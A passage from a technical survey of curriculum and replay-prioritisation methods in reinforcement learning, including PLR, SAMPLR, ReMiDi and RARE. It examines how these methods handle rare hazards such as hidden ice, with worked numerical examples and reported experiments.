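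score = PVL + α × average prediction error

where α is now a weight, usually about 1.

This helps with the first fall from the bridge. A network trained only on safe crossings will predict another one. If it represents safe and fallen states as 0 and 1, its squared error is 1, which raises the score from 0 to 1. This increase doesn't depend on the penalty, though, and it fades as the network learns what a fall looks like. The coin's outcome stays unpredictable, which adds a permanent 0.25 to its PVL of 0.5.

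TRACED also favours levels that seem to help the agent learn other levels. It estimates this *co-learnability* from the average fall in the scores of the levels replayed next. Co-learnability suits general skills better than isolated dangers, because learning to stay on one unusual bridge may not help the agent on any other level.

After the same number of updates, TRACED's mean success rate on test mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms. On walking terrain, its average return was 90, compared with 50 for ACCEL. Removing co-learnability lowered TRACED's return to 78, and removing the prediction error lowered it to 62. Raising the weight on prediction error to 100 cut success in the mazes from 70% to 7%, so prediction error is useful only as a supplement to PVL.

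The table gives the average scores for the three levels when the critic is accurate. The TRACED scores assume a weight of 1, a fully trained prediction network and no co-learnability.

| Score | Bridge | Maze | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0.101 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original PLR score | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1 |
| PVL | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| MaxMC | 0.101 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learnability | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
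| One-step negative advantage | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| PACE, average update | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0 |
| PACE, single episodes | 10.2 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| TRACED | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Most of the scores rank the coin first, which is another reason to let the seed determine chance events or to compare average returns over many runs.

### Hazards that the agent has never survived

MNA gives unsolved levels a score of zero because an over-optimistic critic can make an impossible level appear to have high regret. Checking whether a level is impossible may be as hard as solving it, so Mead and colleagues treat a level as unsolvable until the agent solves it.

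For hazards, this can discard the levels that matter most. Suppose the agent could survive an icy bend by braking early but has always crashed there. The regret is large, but MNA and learnability are both zero, and so are PVL and MaxMC once the critic expects the crash. Even an agent that survives 1% of its attempts has a 90% chance of crashing in all of its first ten.

The rule causes a different problem on levels where the agent should stop. At the collapsed bridge described earlier, driving on has a regret of 100. But if "solved" means reaching the goal, the agent can never solve the level, so the level's score is always zero, however often the agent drives over the edge.

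A designer can avoid the second problem by counting a safe stop as a solution. Solving the first problem requires other evidence that the level is survivable, such as a successful run by a human, a slow planning program, or a scripted driver that brakes early. The training program can then replace the level's zero score before the agent first succeeds. It should also use the return from the successful run as the best achievable return.

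### Choosing prompts for language models

Developers now use the same preference for intermediate difficulty to train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. *Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's accuracy on every question and trains it on the questions where that estimate is closest to 50%. This adds almost no computation, because the estimate comes from a quantity that the training method already learns. On competition mathematics, the model's average single-attempt accuracy was up to 29% higher, in relative terms, than with GRPO, a standard method.

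This selection makes sense for mathematics, where one wrong answer in 1,000 does little harm. But a model might give dangerous instructions once in 1,000 replies to a certain prompt. Its accuracy on that prompt would be 99.9%, so the prompt's learnability would be 0.001, about 1/250 that of a prompt with 50% accuracy. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, which takes only the prompts nearest the target, the model would probably never train on it.

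The accuracy estimate is also too coarse to reveal such a failure, because it leaves out a term that averaged up to 0.004 during training, four times the failure rate in the example. The replay buffer stores only correct answers, so if the model gave the dangerous reply during training, the buffer would not keep it for replay.

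## Correcting for a changed mix of levels

PLR and PAIRED show the agent some levels far more often than it will meet them in deployment. PER corrects for its own oversampling by giving each update an importance weight, and it strengthens this correction during training. Standard PLR, robust PLR and PAIRED have no such correction, so the agent learns from the selected mix of levels as if it were the mix it will meet in deployment.

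In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) call this mismatch *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, where the curriculum is the changing mix of training levels. Whether the shift does harm depends mainly on what the agent can see.

### Hidden ice

Suppose 1% of the roads in deployment are icy. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 on a dry road and −20 on an icy one, while driving slowly earns 0.5 on both. If the agent can see the ice, it learns to drive slowly on icy roads and fast on dry ones. This policy is best whether 1% or 30% of the training roads are icy, so extra practice on ice needn't distort the agent's choices.

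If the agent can't see the ice, it has to make the same choice on both kinds of road. When a share p of the roads is icy, driving fast is worth 1 − 21p on average. This is 0.79 at 1% ice but −5.3 at 30%, the share of episodes that PLR gave to a top-ranked level in an earlier example. Driving slowly is the better choice above about 2.4% ice. An agent trained on 30% ice will therefore drive slowly everywhere, and in deployment at 1% ice it will average 0.5 instead of 0.79.

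The agent often has some evidence about the hidden feature. Suppose there is frost beside 90% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. The chance that a road is icy then depends on both whether there is frost beside it and how common icy roads are.

| What the agent sees | Chance of ice, true mix | Better choice | Chance of ice, 30% mix | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 8.3% | Slow | 79% | Slow |
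| No frost | 0.1% | Fast | 4.5% | Slow |

Under the true mix of levels, the agent should slow down only when it sees frost. It has no reason to learn what frost means from the training mix, where it should drive slowly even without frost.

A hidden feature causes this problem only if it changes the best action. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives this condition formally. If winter tyres raised the payoff for driving fast on ice to 0.9, driving fast would be better on every road and the mix wouldn't matter.

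A changed mix can also hurt when nothing important seems to be hidden from the agent. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) found that in the video game *Miner*, an agent trained with PLR did about as well on the mix that PLR selected as a uniformly trained agent did on the uniform mix, but it did worse when all the training levels counted equally. Adding more training levels didn't help. The mix also keeps changing as the agent learns, and *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) notes that this adds to the instability that the agent's changing policy already causes.

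### Weighting the levels

The simplest correction is to weight each level by its true share divided by its share of training. An icy road gets a weight of 0.01/0.30 = 0.033, and a dry one gets 0.99/0.70 = 1.41. Icy roads then carry 1% of the total weight, and driving fast is again worth 0.79.

A designer could also strengthen the weights gradually, as PER does, by raising them to a power β. The influence of ice would fall from 30% at β = 0 to 6% at β = 0.5 and 1% at β = 1. The agent would switch to driving fast when β reached about 0.76. To keep the fully corrected agent from driving fast, the designer would have to set the penalty for doing so on ice above 49.

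Unequal weights make many estimates less accurate. For a quantity unrelated to ice, such as the average length of a journey, 1,000 weighted levels give an estimate only about as accurate as 714 levels drawn from the true mix. But the weighted estimate of the value of driving fast is more accurate, which is the usual benefit of importance sampling for rare events. Its variance per level is 0.91, compared with 4.37 under the true mix, because the training mix contains many more of the icy roads that make the value uncertain.

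Weighting quickly becomes less efficient as the number of hidden features in a level grows. Suppose a road has ten stretches, each with a 1% chance of ice in deployment and a 30% chance in training. A level's weight is the product of the weights of its ten stretches. Only 2.8% of the training levels are dry throughout, and each of those has a weight of 32. By the same measure, 1,000 weighted levels are equivalent to about 34 unweighted ones.

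Weighting also increases variance if the curriculum makes the hazard too rare. If only 0.1% of the single-stretch training roads are icy, each icy road has a weight of 10, and the estimated value of driving fast has about nine times the variance it would have under the true mix.

Weighting levels by a visible feature also fails if the curriculum changes what that feature means. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) tested this in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning* with a version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A hidden variable determines both the colour of the box and the reward for pushing it to the goal. Three quarters of the time, the box is blue and the reward is −10; otherwise, the box is yellow and the reward is 10.

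A curriculum can make every box yellow without changing the hidden variable. Pushing a yellow box then gives an average reward of −5, so the agent learns never to push one. PLR and three other curriculum methods failed in this way. A level editor could cause the same failure by adding or removing frost without changing the ice.

Li and colleagues derive a test for which features a curriculum can safely change. A feature passes if, once we know what the agent sees and does, learning that the designer changed the feature doesn't help us predict the rewards that follow. The starting positions of the agent and the box pass this test, but the colour of the box doesn't.

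### How SAMPLR works

Another remedy is to use the curriculum to choose only the visible features and draw the hidden ones from their true distribution. Jiang and colleagues call this *naive grounding*. It removes the distortion, but 99% of the training roads will again be dry, so the agent gets hardly any practice at controlling a skid.

Their own method, *SAMPLR*, keeps the extra icy roads but changes what the agent learns from them. It is based on a *grounded* value function, which averages over the hidden features that are consistent with the agent's experience so far:

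U(π | τ) = Σ_θ P(θ | τ) · U(π | τ, θ)

Here τ is the history of what the agent has observed and done, and θ is a possible setting of the hidden features. The *posterior*, P(θ | τ), is the probability of that setting given the history. It is proportional to the setting's true frequency multiplied by the probability of the history under that setting. The curriculum therefore determines which histories the agent trains on, but the agent's expectations about what happens next should still follow the true distribution.

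SAMPLR uses robust PLR to choose levels, and trains on a replayed level as follows:

1. The agent drives on the chosen level, which may have much more ice than usual.
2. At each step, the program computes the posterior for the hidden features from their true frequencies and the history so far.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion, then redraws the hidden features from the posterior.
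4. The second simulator carries out the agent's action, which produces a *fictitious transition* with its own reward and next state.
5. The agent trains on the fictitious transition, and PLR uses the same transition to score the level.

At the start of a drive, the agent has no evidence of ice, so the second simulator makes the road icy only 1% of the time. The agent therefore learns that driving fast is worth 0.79, even if 30% of the chosen roads are icy. If the car begins to skid, that is evidence of ice, so the redrawn road will usually be icy too. The agent can then practise recovering from skids far more often than it would under the true mix, without learning to expect ice on every road.

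SAMPLR redraws the transitions instead of weighting them, so no transition gets an extreme weight. This requires a second simulator that can copy any state of the first, or a learned model in its place.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the curriculum selects the levels with the highest regret, a policy trained in this way to within ε of the optimum is within ε of the best possible grounded value on every level. Training on the true mix guarantees this only on average. If a level occurs once in 10,000 draws and ε is 0.01, the average guarantee still allows the policy to fall 100 short of the best possible value on that level.

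### Fruit and black ice

The first experiment used a game in which the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The agent can't see which fruit is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and earns a reward of 3, and the banana is correct 30% of the time and earns a reward of 10. Always eating the banana is therefore better, because it earns an average of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

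Robust PLR did worst because its curriculum kept switching which fruit was usually correct, so the agent never settled on one. Domain randomisation used the right frequencies, but its agent rarely got through the rooms and its average return levelled off at about 1. Naive grounding solved both problems by fixing the frequency at 70% and letting PLR choose the rooms. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding here because the hidden feature has no effect until the last step. Robust PLR did the most harm when the true frequency was close to 77%, where the two choices are equally good.

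The second experiment used the car-racing simulator with black ice, which the agent can't see and on which the car can neither brake nor accelerate. The proportion of icy track varied between levels, with an average of about 6%. The program updated its estimate of this proportion as the car drove. For example, if 12 of the first 20 sections were icy, its estimate for the remaining sections would be 36%.

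The table shows the average returns on the Formula 1 circuits.

| Ice on the test track | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR performed better on heavy ice and lost almost no performance under the true distribution. Robust PLR did worst throughout. It showed the agent less ice than domain randomisation did, so too much ice in training can't explain the result. Ice was probably rarer because returns are higher on ice-free tracks, which leaves more room for regret. A designer therefore can't assume that a regret-based curriculum will oversample a hidden hazard, and should measure how often the hazard appears in training.

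These results show that the correction works when the posterior is exact, as it was here because the program had access to the true distribution and to information about which visited sections were icy. They don't show how SAMPLR handles a severe failure. The return depended on how much of the track the agent drove and how quickly, so an agent that slid on ice lost progress but received no large penalty.

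### When the true mix is uncertain

Both weights and SAMPLR require knowing the true frequency of each hidden feature, which UED was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating it from data if necessary, but this is difficult for rare hazards. If a designer records 100 drives and 1% of roads are icy, there is a 37% chance that none of the drives includes ice. The estimated frequency would then be zero, so SAMPLR would redraw every road as dry and the agent would never learn from a skid. There is also an 8% chance that three or more drives include ice, in which case driving slowly would wrongly appear to be the better choice.

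Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2018), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, correct for the shift without computing a posterior. Their method searches for the training mix that most improves the policy's average return under the true distribution. A mix with 30% ice might help the agent learn to control the car at first, but the method could drop that mix once it made the agent too cautious. The method still needs the true frequencies to measure the improvement.

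If the designer has sample levels but doesn't know their distribution, DRED can train a model to generate similar ones. Garcin and colleagues tested it on mazes in which moss marks the way to the goal and lava marks the wrong way. Methods that generated levels without restriction broke this pattern, and their agents did poorly even on the original mazes. DRED's average return on new mazes was 1.2 times that of the next best method, and it solved about twice as many of the unusual mazes that still followed the pattern. But DRED learned from only 512 sample mazes. If a hazard occurs in one level in 10,000, a sample of that size has only a 5% chance of containing it, and the model is unlikely to generate a hazard that isn't in its sample.

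### The case for leaving the shift in place

Correcting the mix makes sense if the aim is a high average return and the true frequencies of the levels are known. If the aim is to limit the worst case, the agent may need the changed mix.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the agent can see which level it is on, a policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best average return on every possible mix of levels. They also prove that only such policies have this property. A designer who doesn't know the deployment mix therefore has a good reason to train for minimax regret.

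Correcting for the changed mix could undo the benefit of prioritising levels. In the cheese mazes, regret-based methods succeeded by showing the agent more of the 1% of mazes with the cheese away from the corner, and importance weights would reduce the influence of those mazes to 1% again. ACCEL could succeed even when the original mix contained no such mazes, provided its edits could move the cheese, but full correction would give those edited mazes a weight of zero. The changed mix did no harm in this task because the mouse could see the whole maze.

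When ice is hidden and rare, protecting against the worst case lowers the average return. Driving fast has a regret of 20.5 on ice and 0 on a dry road, while driving slowly has a regret of 0 on ice and 0.5 on a dry road. The minimax regret policy drives fast only 2.4% of the time, so its regret is 0.49 on both. At 1% ice, its average return is 0.51, which is 0.28 less than that of always driving fast.

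The theorem for partly hidden levels allows for exactly this loss. *Irreducible regret* is the lowest average regret that any policy can achieve with the information it has. For the deployment mix, always driving fast achieves this minimum of 0.01 × 20.5 = 0.205. The worst mix has an irreducible regret of 0.49, so the minimax regret policy may lose an extra 0.28, the difference between the two.

That loss may be worth accepting if the designer is unsure how common ice is. Driving fast averages −1.1 if 10% of roads turn out to be icy, while driving slowly still averages 0.5. If the designer expects 1% of roads to be icy but thinks there is more than about a 15% chance that the figure is 10%, driving slowly has the higher average return.

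Dennis and colleagues suggest that UED may be unnecessary when the designer has an accurate model of the test environment or can easily list all the important cases. An accurate model is not enough for rare hazards, though, because sampling from it at natural rates would still give the agent too little practice.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

Irreducible regret can also prevent the agent from practising other skills, as at the foggy fork described earlier. A curriculum that always selects the level with the highest regret will keep returning to the hidden ice, where regret is stuck at 0.49. The agent may then never practise merging in front of a lorry if its regret there is only 0.3.

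Beukman and colleagues trace this regret stagnation to the minimax regret rule, which treats all policies with the same worst-case regret as equally good, whether or not the agent can merge. They propose a refinement called *Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret*, which ReMiDi implements.

ReMiDi works in rounds. It settles the agent's behaviour on the highest-regret levels first, then moves on to the rest. In each round, the agent may change its behaviour only in histories that couldn't have occurred in earlier rounds. Beukman and colleagues prove that the overall worst-case regret stays at its minimum and that the worst regret on the remaining levels never rises from one round to the next.

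In the driving example, the first round fixes how the agent drives on roads that might be icy. The second can teach it to merge, because the agent can tell those levels from the others by the sight of a lorry. But ReMiDi doesn't make the agent less cautious on dry roads that look the same as icy ones, because its behaviour there is already fixed. Correcting that requires the true frequency of ice, which SAMPLR uses.

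The experiments used exact regret to make the problem as clear as possible. In one, the curriculum could choose between ordinary mazes and T-shaped ones, where the agent had to guess which way to turn. Guessing left a regret of 1 in the T-mazes, while regret in the ordinary mazes was never above 0.9. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on to the ordinary mazes and learned to solve them.

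In another experiment, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. When the answer was hidden, both methods were right about 1 time in 64, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi was always right, but robust PLR failed because it had hardly ever trained on such levels. Another test used four simulated robots, with some levels that required walking and others that required an action the agent had no way to guess. Average returns for walking ranged from 193 to 344 with ReMiDi and from −50 to 126 with robust PLR.

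Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem on earlier benchmarks. This is partly because agents can do well on all the levels of many benchmarks, and partly because current estimates of regret are too inaccurate for a training method to keep selecting the same levels. The researchers expect stagnation to matter more as the estimates improve.

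ReMiDi also requires knowing which histories can occur on which levels. Its implementation doesn't return to earlier levels, so the agent could forget what it learned on them.

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* presents learnability as an alternative to regret, because irreducible regret does not indicate how much the agent can learn. But a T-maze, like the coin toss in the earlier comparison of scores, gets the highest possible learnability even though the agent has nothing left to learn.

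Stagnation can also undermine SAMPLR, which assumes that any level that could occur in deployment could also appear in training. Beukman and colleagues point out that a regret-maximising adversary may select only levels with irreducible regret. Redrawing hidden features can't give the agent practice in situations it never reaches, so a designer who uses SAMPLR should also guarantee each known hazard a minimum share of training.

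## Setting priorities by measured safety

Reserving a minimum share of training for hazards covers only those the designer already knows about. TD errors, learnability and estimated regret can point to others, but they are indirect signs of danger. A more direct method is to run the current policy many times from each state being compared, count how often it fails, and train more on the states where it fails most often.

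### Counting failures during training

In *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, Gros, Groß and colleagues (2023) pause training at regular intervals to do this. Their main test is Racetrack, a grid game in which a car has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. On each move, the agent can change the car's speed by one unit along each axis, but the ground is slippery and the change fails 10% or 50% of the time, depending on the map. An agent trained for average return can do well overall but badly from a few squares, such as those in a dead end, where it first has to drive away from the goal.

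After the first 10,000 training episodes, and then at intervals of 10,000, the program places the car on each free square and estimates its chance of reaching the goal. It uses *statistical model checking*, which repeats a simulation until the estimate is accurate enough. By a standard bound, the chance that the estimate is off by more than ε is at most κ after

n = ln(2/κ) / (2ε²)

runs. With ε and κ both at 0.05, as in their training, this is 738 runs from each square.

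Let E_i be the estimated performance from square i, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version of the method changes where new episodes start. It picks square i with a probability proportional to

β_i · (1 − E_i + ε_p)

where β_i is the square's usual share of starts and ε_p is a constant of 0.2 that keeps every square in training. The other version changes replay. It gives each stored transition the priority (1 − E_i + ε_p)^α, where i is the square on which its episode began. If three equally common squares have success rates of 95%, 90% and 30%, the first version gives them 17%, 21% and 62% of the new episodes.

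The agent still trains on ordinary rewards, so the priorities can be based on a safety measure that would make a poor reward. Gros and colleagues found that the car learned to drive in circles when the penalty for crashes was high. Prioritising by the chance of reaching the goal puts more training on the dangerous squares without raising the penalty.

Compared with a Deep Q-Network, with or without PER, the method reduced the variance in return between squares by up to about 40% and slightly raised the average return. It also made the car more likely to reach the goal from the hardest squares of the two more complex maps. On the simplest map, it didn't improve the average chance of reaching the goal. All these results come from the best of several training runs, so they don't show how reliably the method works.

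At these settings, the method can't respond to rare failures. A square with a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 has a priority of 0.201 and a safe one has 0.2, a difference far smaller than the measurement error of up to 0.05. Scoring squares by average return doesn't help if there are only two outcomes, because scaling the returns so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 turns the average into the success rate, whatever the penalty. Lowering ε_p to 0.0001 would give the risky square 11 times the priority of the safe one, but estimating its crash rate to within half its value takes about 15,000 runs.

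### Restarting from dangerous states

The method also needs start states all over the map. If every journey begins at the same place, it has nothing to choose between. Gros, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages*, remove this requirement by restarting episodes from states that the agent has visited before. Their method, RARE, keeps these states in an archive and repeats the following steps:

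1. The program picks a start state, either an original one or one from the archive.
2. It restores that state in the simulator. If the simulator can't do this, a second policy drives the agent there.
3. The agent plays and learns from that point. The program adds a visited state to the archive if the critic's estimates before and after it don't fit the reward, or if the state looks unfamiliar to a separate network.
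4. After 10,000 episodes, the program cuts the archive to a fixed size. It keeps either the most relevant state from each cluster of similar states or a set of states that are as far apart as possible.
5. It estimates the current policy's performance from every remaining state by repeated simulation, and sets new priorities.

A hazard gets extra training only if the archive keeps it, and on the Maze map the archive keeps 151 of up to 155,136 states. Measuring the safety of those 151 states also takes about 111,000 simulated episodes by the bound above, compared with 10,000 training episodes between evaluations.

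The priorities depend on estimated regret:

R̂(s) = E_best(s) − E_π(s)

E_π(s) is the current policy's estimated performance from state s, and E_best(s) is the highest estimate from earlier evaluations of similar states. If the program has never evaluated a similar state, it sets E_best to 1. The comparison comes from maximum Monte Carlo, but here both terms are averages over many runs, so a single lucky outcome can't inflate the score.

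RARE has two versions. *RAREID* uses the regret to choose start states, with probabilities proportional to

(1 − ψ) · (R̂(s) + ε_p) for an original start state

ψ · (R̂(s) + ε_p) for an archived state

Here ψ is the average performance from the original start states, limited to the range from 0.2 to 0.8. While the agent still fails at the original task, an original start state gets up to four times the weight of an archived one with the same regret. Once it succeeds, the ratio reverses. (The published formula divides by the sum of 1 − R̂ + ε_p, which doesn't make the probabilities add up to 1. An implementation should divide by the sum of the weights instead.)

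*RAREPR* uses the regret for replay. It starts half of its episodes from original states and half from archived ones, which it picks uniformly. Each transition then gets the priority

(1 − ψ) · (R̂(s₀) + ε_p)^α or ψ · (R̂(s₀) + ε_p)^α

depending on whether s₀, the state in which its episode began, was original or archived. In a driving simulator, the archive could hold whole traffic scenes. RAREID would then be a form of level replay that scores each scene by measured failures instead of TD errors.

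### Failures that training cannot prevent

To test whether regret was necessary, Gros and colleagues designed a map with a narrow alley at the bottom, where even the best policy often crashes because the car's controls sometimes fail. They compared RARE with a version that used the failure rate, 1 − E_π(s), in place of regret.

The version of RAREID without regret learned to get through the alley, but kept returning there after it had little left to learn. Go-Explore, which also restarts from archived states, never learned to get through. The version with regret still trained in the alley often enough to solve it, then spent more time on states where it could improve. It also achieved a clearly higher return and a higher chance of reaching the goal than the version without regret.

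The table shows how this works for three states with invented success rates. It uses ψ = 0.5 and ε_p = 0.2, and leaves out a further rescaling of the regret.

| State | Current success | Best found so far | Share of starts by failure rate | Share of starts by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting line | 50% | 60% | 29% | 24% |
| Wide bend | 40% | 90% | 33% | 56% |
| Narrow alley | 30% | 35% | 38% | 20% |

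Prioritising by failure rate puts the alley ahead of the bend, even though success can rise by only 5 percentage points in the alley and by 50 in the bend. Prioritising by regret puts the bend first.

Like the earlier estimates of regret, RARE's can miss hazards that the agent has never survived, though not immediately. Suppose the agent always crashes on an icy bend and has done no better in similar states. At the first evaluation, E_best is 1, so R̂ + ε_p is 1.2. At the next, E_best is 0 and the sum falls to 0.2. The agent therefore has one interval of 10,000 episodes to survive the bend at least occasionally before RARE treats it like the alley. Here too, a scripted driver's success rate could serve as E_best.

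RARE uses no importance weights, but it needs them less than PER does because its priorities depend on where an episode began, not on how it ended. If an action in a given state leads to a crash once in 1,000 times, the replayed outcomes keep that ratio on average, so the critic doesn't learn to overestimate the risk. The exception is a hidden feature such as black ice. If the restored states overrepresent it, the agent will learn to expect it too often.

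### What the RARE experiments measured

On one Racetrack map, a Deep Q-Network reached the goal with a probability of 0.50, Go-Explore with 0.65 and RARE with 0.74. Go-Explore prefers archived states that the agent has rarely seen, regardless of how safely the agent handles them. In the full comparison, both versions of RARE beat the Deep Q-Network, PER and Go-Explore on the two harder maps and did about as well on the third. The PER agents used α = 1, which prioritises more strongly than the usual 0.6.

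The other test was a MiniGrid puzzle in which the agent had to open a door and avoid moving obstacles. The Deep Q-Network never found the goal, with or without PER. Go-Explore found it, and both versions of RARE performed better than Go-Explore.

These are small grid worlds, and RARE's agent still failed about a quarter of the time in the first example. The chance of reaching the goal is also only a partial measure of safety, because a crash counts the same as a car still on the track after 100 moves. The averages also leave out every agent that never reached the goal. If three of five agents reach it 90% of the time and the other two never do, the reported figure is 0.90, although the average over all five is 0.54.

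In *Lifting the RARE Algorithm to Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Scherer (2025) tested RARE on simulated robots that had to avoid obstacles. Any safety violation ended the episode. When the task was to drive in circles, RARE mostly matched or improved on the standard agents' survival rates, with five training runs per setting. Results were mixed on a harder task, driving to a series of goals, which had only one run per setting. In one case with sparse rewards, RAREID raised a car's average return from 1.30 to 5.58 but reduced its chance of surviving the episode from 85% to 36%.

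Scherer set RARE's priorities by return in these experiments, so they gave no preference to survival. But a high survival rate doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Scherer suspects that the standard agent survived mostly by doing very little. A designer could set the priorities by survival and separately require a minimum level of task performance.

### Separate buffers for failures

A simpler approach is to store transitions from failed episodes in one buffer and all other transitions in another, then draw a fixed share of each batch from each buffer. Ordinary experience then can't overwrite the data from old crashes.

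*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) uses this design to train a *safety critic*, which predicts the probability of staying safe over the next few steps. With a single buffer, the critic would train mostly on safe transitions once the policy improved, and could forget earlier kinds of failure. After training, the critic also helps filter out unsafe actions.

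A failure buffer can also reduce the share of collisions in the training data. In *Biased-Attention Guided Risk Prediction for Safe Decision-Making at Unsignalized Intersections* (2025), a simulated car drives almost at random at first and has so many collisions that training on all of them could make it overcautious. Sampling equal numbers of collision and safe episodes lowers the share of collisions early in training and raises it later. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) applies the same idea to recorded data, with an adjustable share of collisions in each batch.

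*Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the direct evidence that separate buffers help. It compares no buffer, one shared buffer, and separate buffers for good and bad experiences in simulated mazes, measuring both collisions and route length. Separate buffers made learning more stable and gave the agent more detailed estimates of where punishment lay, but hardly changed its estimates of reward.

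These labels are easy to get in a simulator, which can detect collisions automatically, but on a real road each one requires a crash. The outcome also doesn't show which step caused the failure. *Zero-Shot, Safe and Time-Efficient UAV Navigation via Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a method that holds a drone's newest transitions in a temporary pool until the episode ends, then moves them to a success or failure pool. If the temporary pool fills up first, its oldest transitions go straight to the success pool. If the pool holds 100 steps and the drone crashes at step 300, the first 200 steps count as successes, even if one of them caused the crash.

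Unlike RARE, a failure buffer selects transitions by how the episode ended, which can badly distort the critic's estimates. For example, an action that returns −100 once in 1,000 times and 1 otherwise has an expected return of 0.899. If half of each batch comes from the losses, a critic trained with the squared error will value the action at −49.5. Weighting each loss by 0.002 and each good outcome by 1.998 corrects this. For a safety critic, which predicts the probability of a loss, the designer can instead correct the prediction afterwards. Balanced batches would lead it to predict a 50% chance of a loss for this action, and dividing the odds by 999 gives the correct 0.1%.

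A fixed share also makes overfitting more likely when there are few failures. If half of every batch of 32 comes from ten crash transitions, the agent trains on each of them 1.6 times per batch on average.

### Measuring risk on the road

A driving program can often detect danger before a crash. *Dynamic Residual Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Safety-Critical Scenarios Decision-Making* (2025) bases replay partly on *time to collision*, how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course. It also uses *post-encroachment time*, the gap between one vehicle leaving a spot and another reaching it. Shorter times give a transition a higher risk score, between w₀ and 1, and its chance of being replayed is proportional to that score.

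These scores need very little computation, include near misses, and don't fall when the critic learns to predict the danger. But the most dangerous transition can get at most 1/w₀ times the priority of a routine one. If w₀ is 0.1, ten crashes among 100,000 otherwise routine transitions get 0.1% of the draws, slightly less than in the earlier PER example with α = 0.6. A formula can also miss a danger that its designer didn't foresee. For instance, one that measures only the risk of hitting other vehicles would miss a car sliding toward the edge of an empty bridge.

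In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) also account for how much harm a collision would do. They give the agent a separate cost that combines the probability of a collision with its severity for everyone on the road. The agent maximises its return subject to a limit on the expected cost. Its replay priorities combine the TD errors of the reward critic and a cost critic, with importance weights.

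A separate cost critic prevents a large reward from hiding a danger, but a dangerous manoeuvre still loses priority once the critic has learned to predict its cost. Using the predicted cost itself as the priority would avoid this.

The cost label depends on everyone's predicted path. A neural network predicts the paths of other vehicles, while pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths with some random variation. The program calculates a collision probability only if the expected paths overlap. A vehicle that will probably stay in its lane therefore adds nothing to the cost, even if it has a small chance of swerving.

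On recorded traffic, Li and Okhrin found that their agent created less risk than the agents they compared it with, and still drove well. This result measures safety, not just return. However, the agent trained on the same measure, so the test would also miss any danger that the cost formula misses.

### Learning to recognise danger

When no simple formula is good enough, a model can learn to predict danger from data. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, predict *criticality*, the probability that a dangerous event will happen within a set time. They don't use criticality for replay, but it could serve as a priority.

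Criticality is hard to predict because safe examples outnumber dangerous ones by more than 10,000 to 1 in their data. A model that detects every dangerous state but also wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each dangerous state. If a replay method relied on that model, about 99% of its extra training would go to false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.01% would reduce that share to about half.

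Bai and colleagues therefore train their model in three stages. The first removes states that are obviously safe. The second trains a classifier with two branches, one on balanced samples and the other on random samples. The third fine-tunes the classifier using only episodes that end in the dangerous event. In a simulated lunar landing and a two-legged walking task, the model found more of the dangerous states than standard methods did, with fewer false alarms.

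All the episodes in the third stage end badly, so the model may overstate the probability of danger unless the designer corrects for this. The lunar-landing data also came from a well-trained agent. A beginner crashes in different situations, so to set priorities with the model's predictions, the designer would have to keep collecting labels and updating the model as the agent learned.

Priorities can also come from a pretrained model. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to score short video clips of the agent. A transition's priority is its clip's score multiplied by the size of its TD error. Up to half of each batch is sampled according to these priorities, and the rest is sampled uniformly. The model scores each clip only once, and the method makes each training step about 12% slower.

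On the largest version of a puzzle with a key and a locked door, the method's average success rate was 92%, compared with 48% for PER and 24% for uniform replay. The experiments measured success and learning speed, not safety, and the model scored clips for progress on the task. A clip of a crash would probably get a low score, which would reduce its priority. The uniform half of the batch guarantees each transition only half the share it would get under uniform replay.

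A designer could ask the model to look for danger instead, but the model would have to recognise the danger by sight. When Sharony and colleagues changed the images so that traps looked like goals, the agent learned more slowly. When they replaced the objects with random patterns, the method did no better than PER. Black ice would pose the same problem because it is hard to see.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) uses a separate guard model to check a language model's reasoning for danger as it unfolds. If the guard model marks two positions in a row as unsafe, the program stores the reasoning up to that point in a replay buffer. The language model later trains from these unsafe beginnings and learns to recover, much as a RARE agent practises from a restored state.

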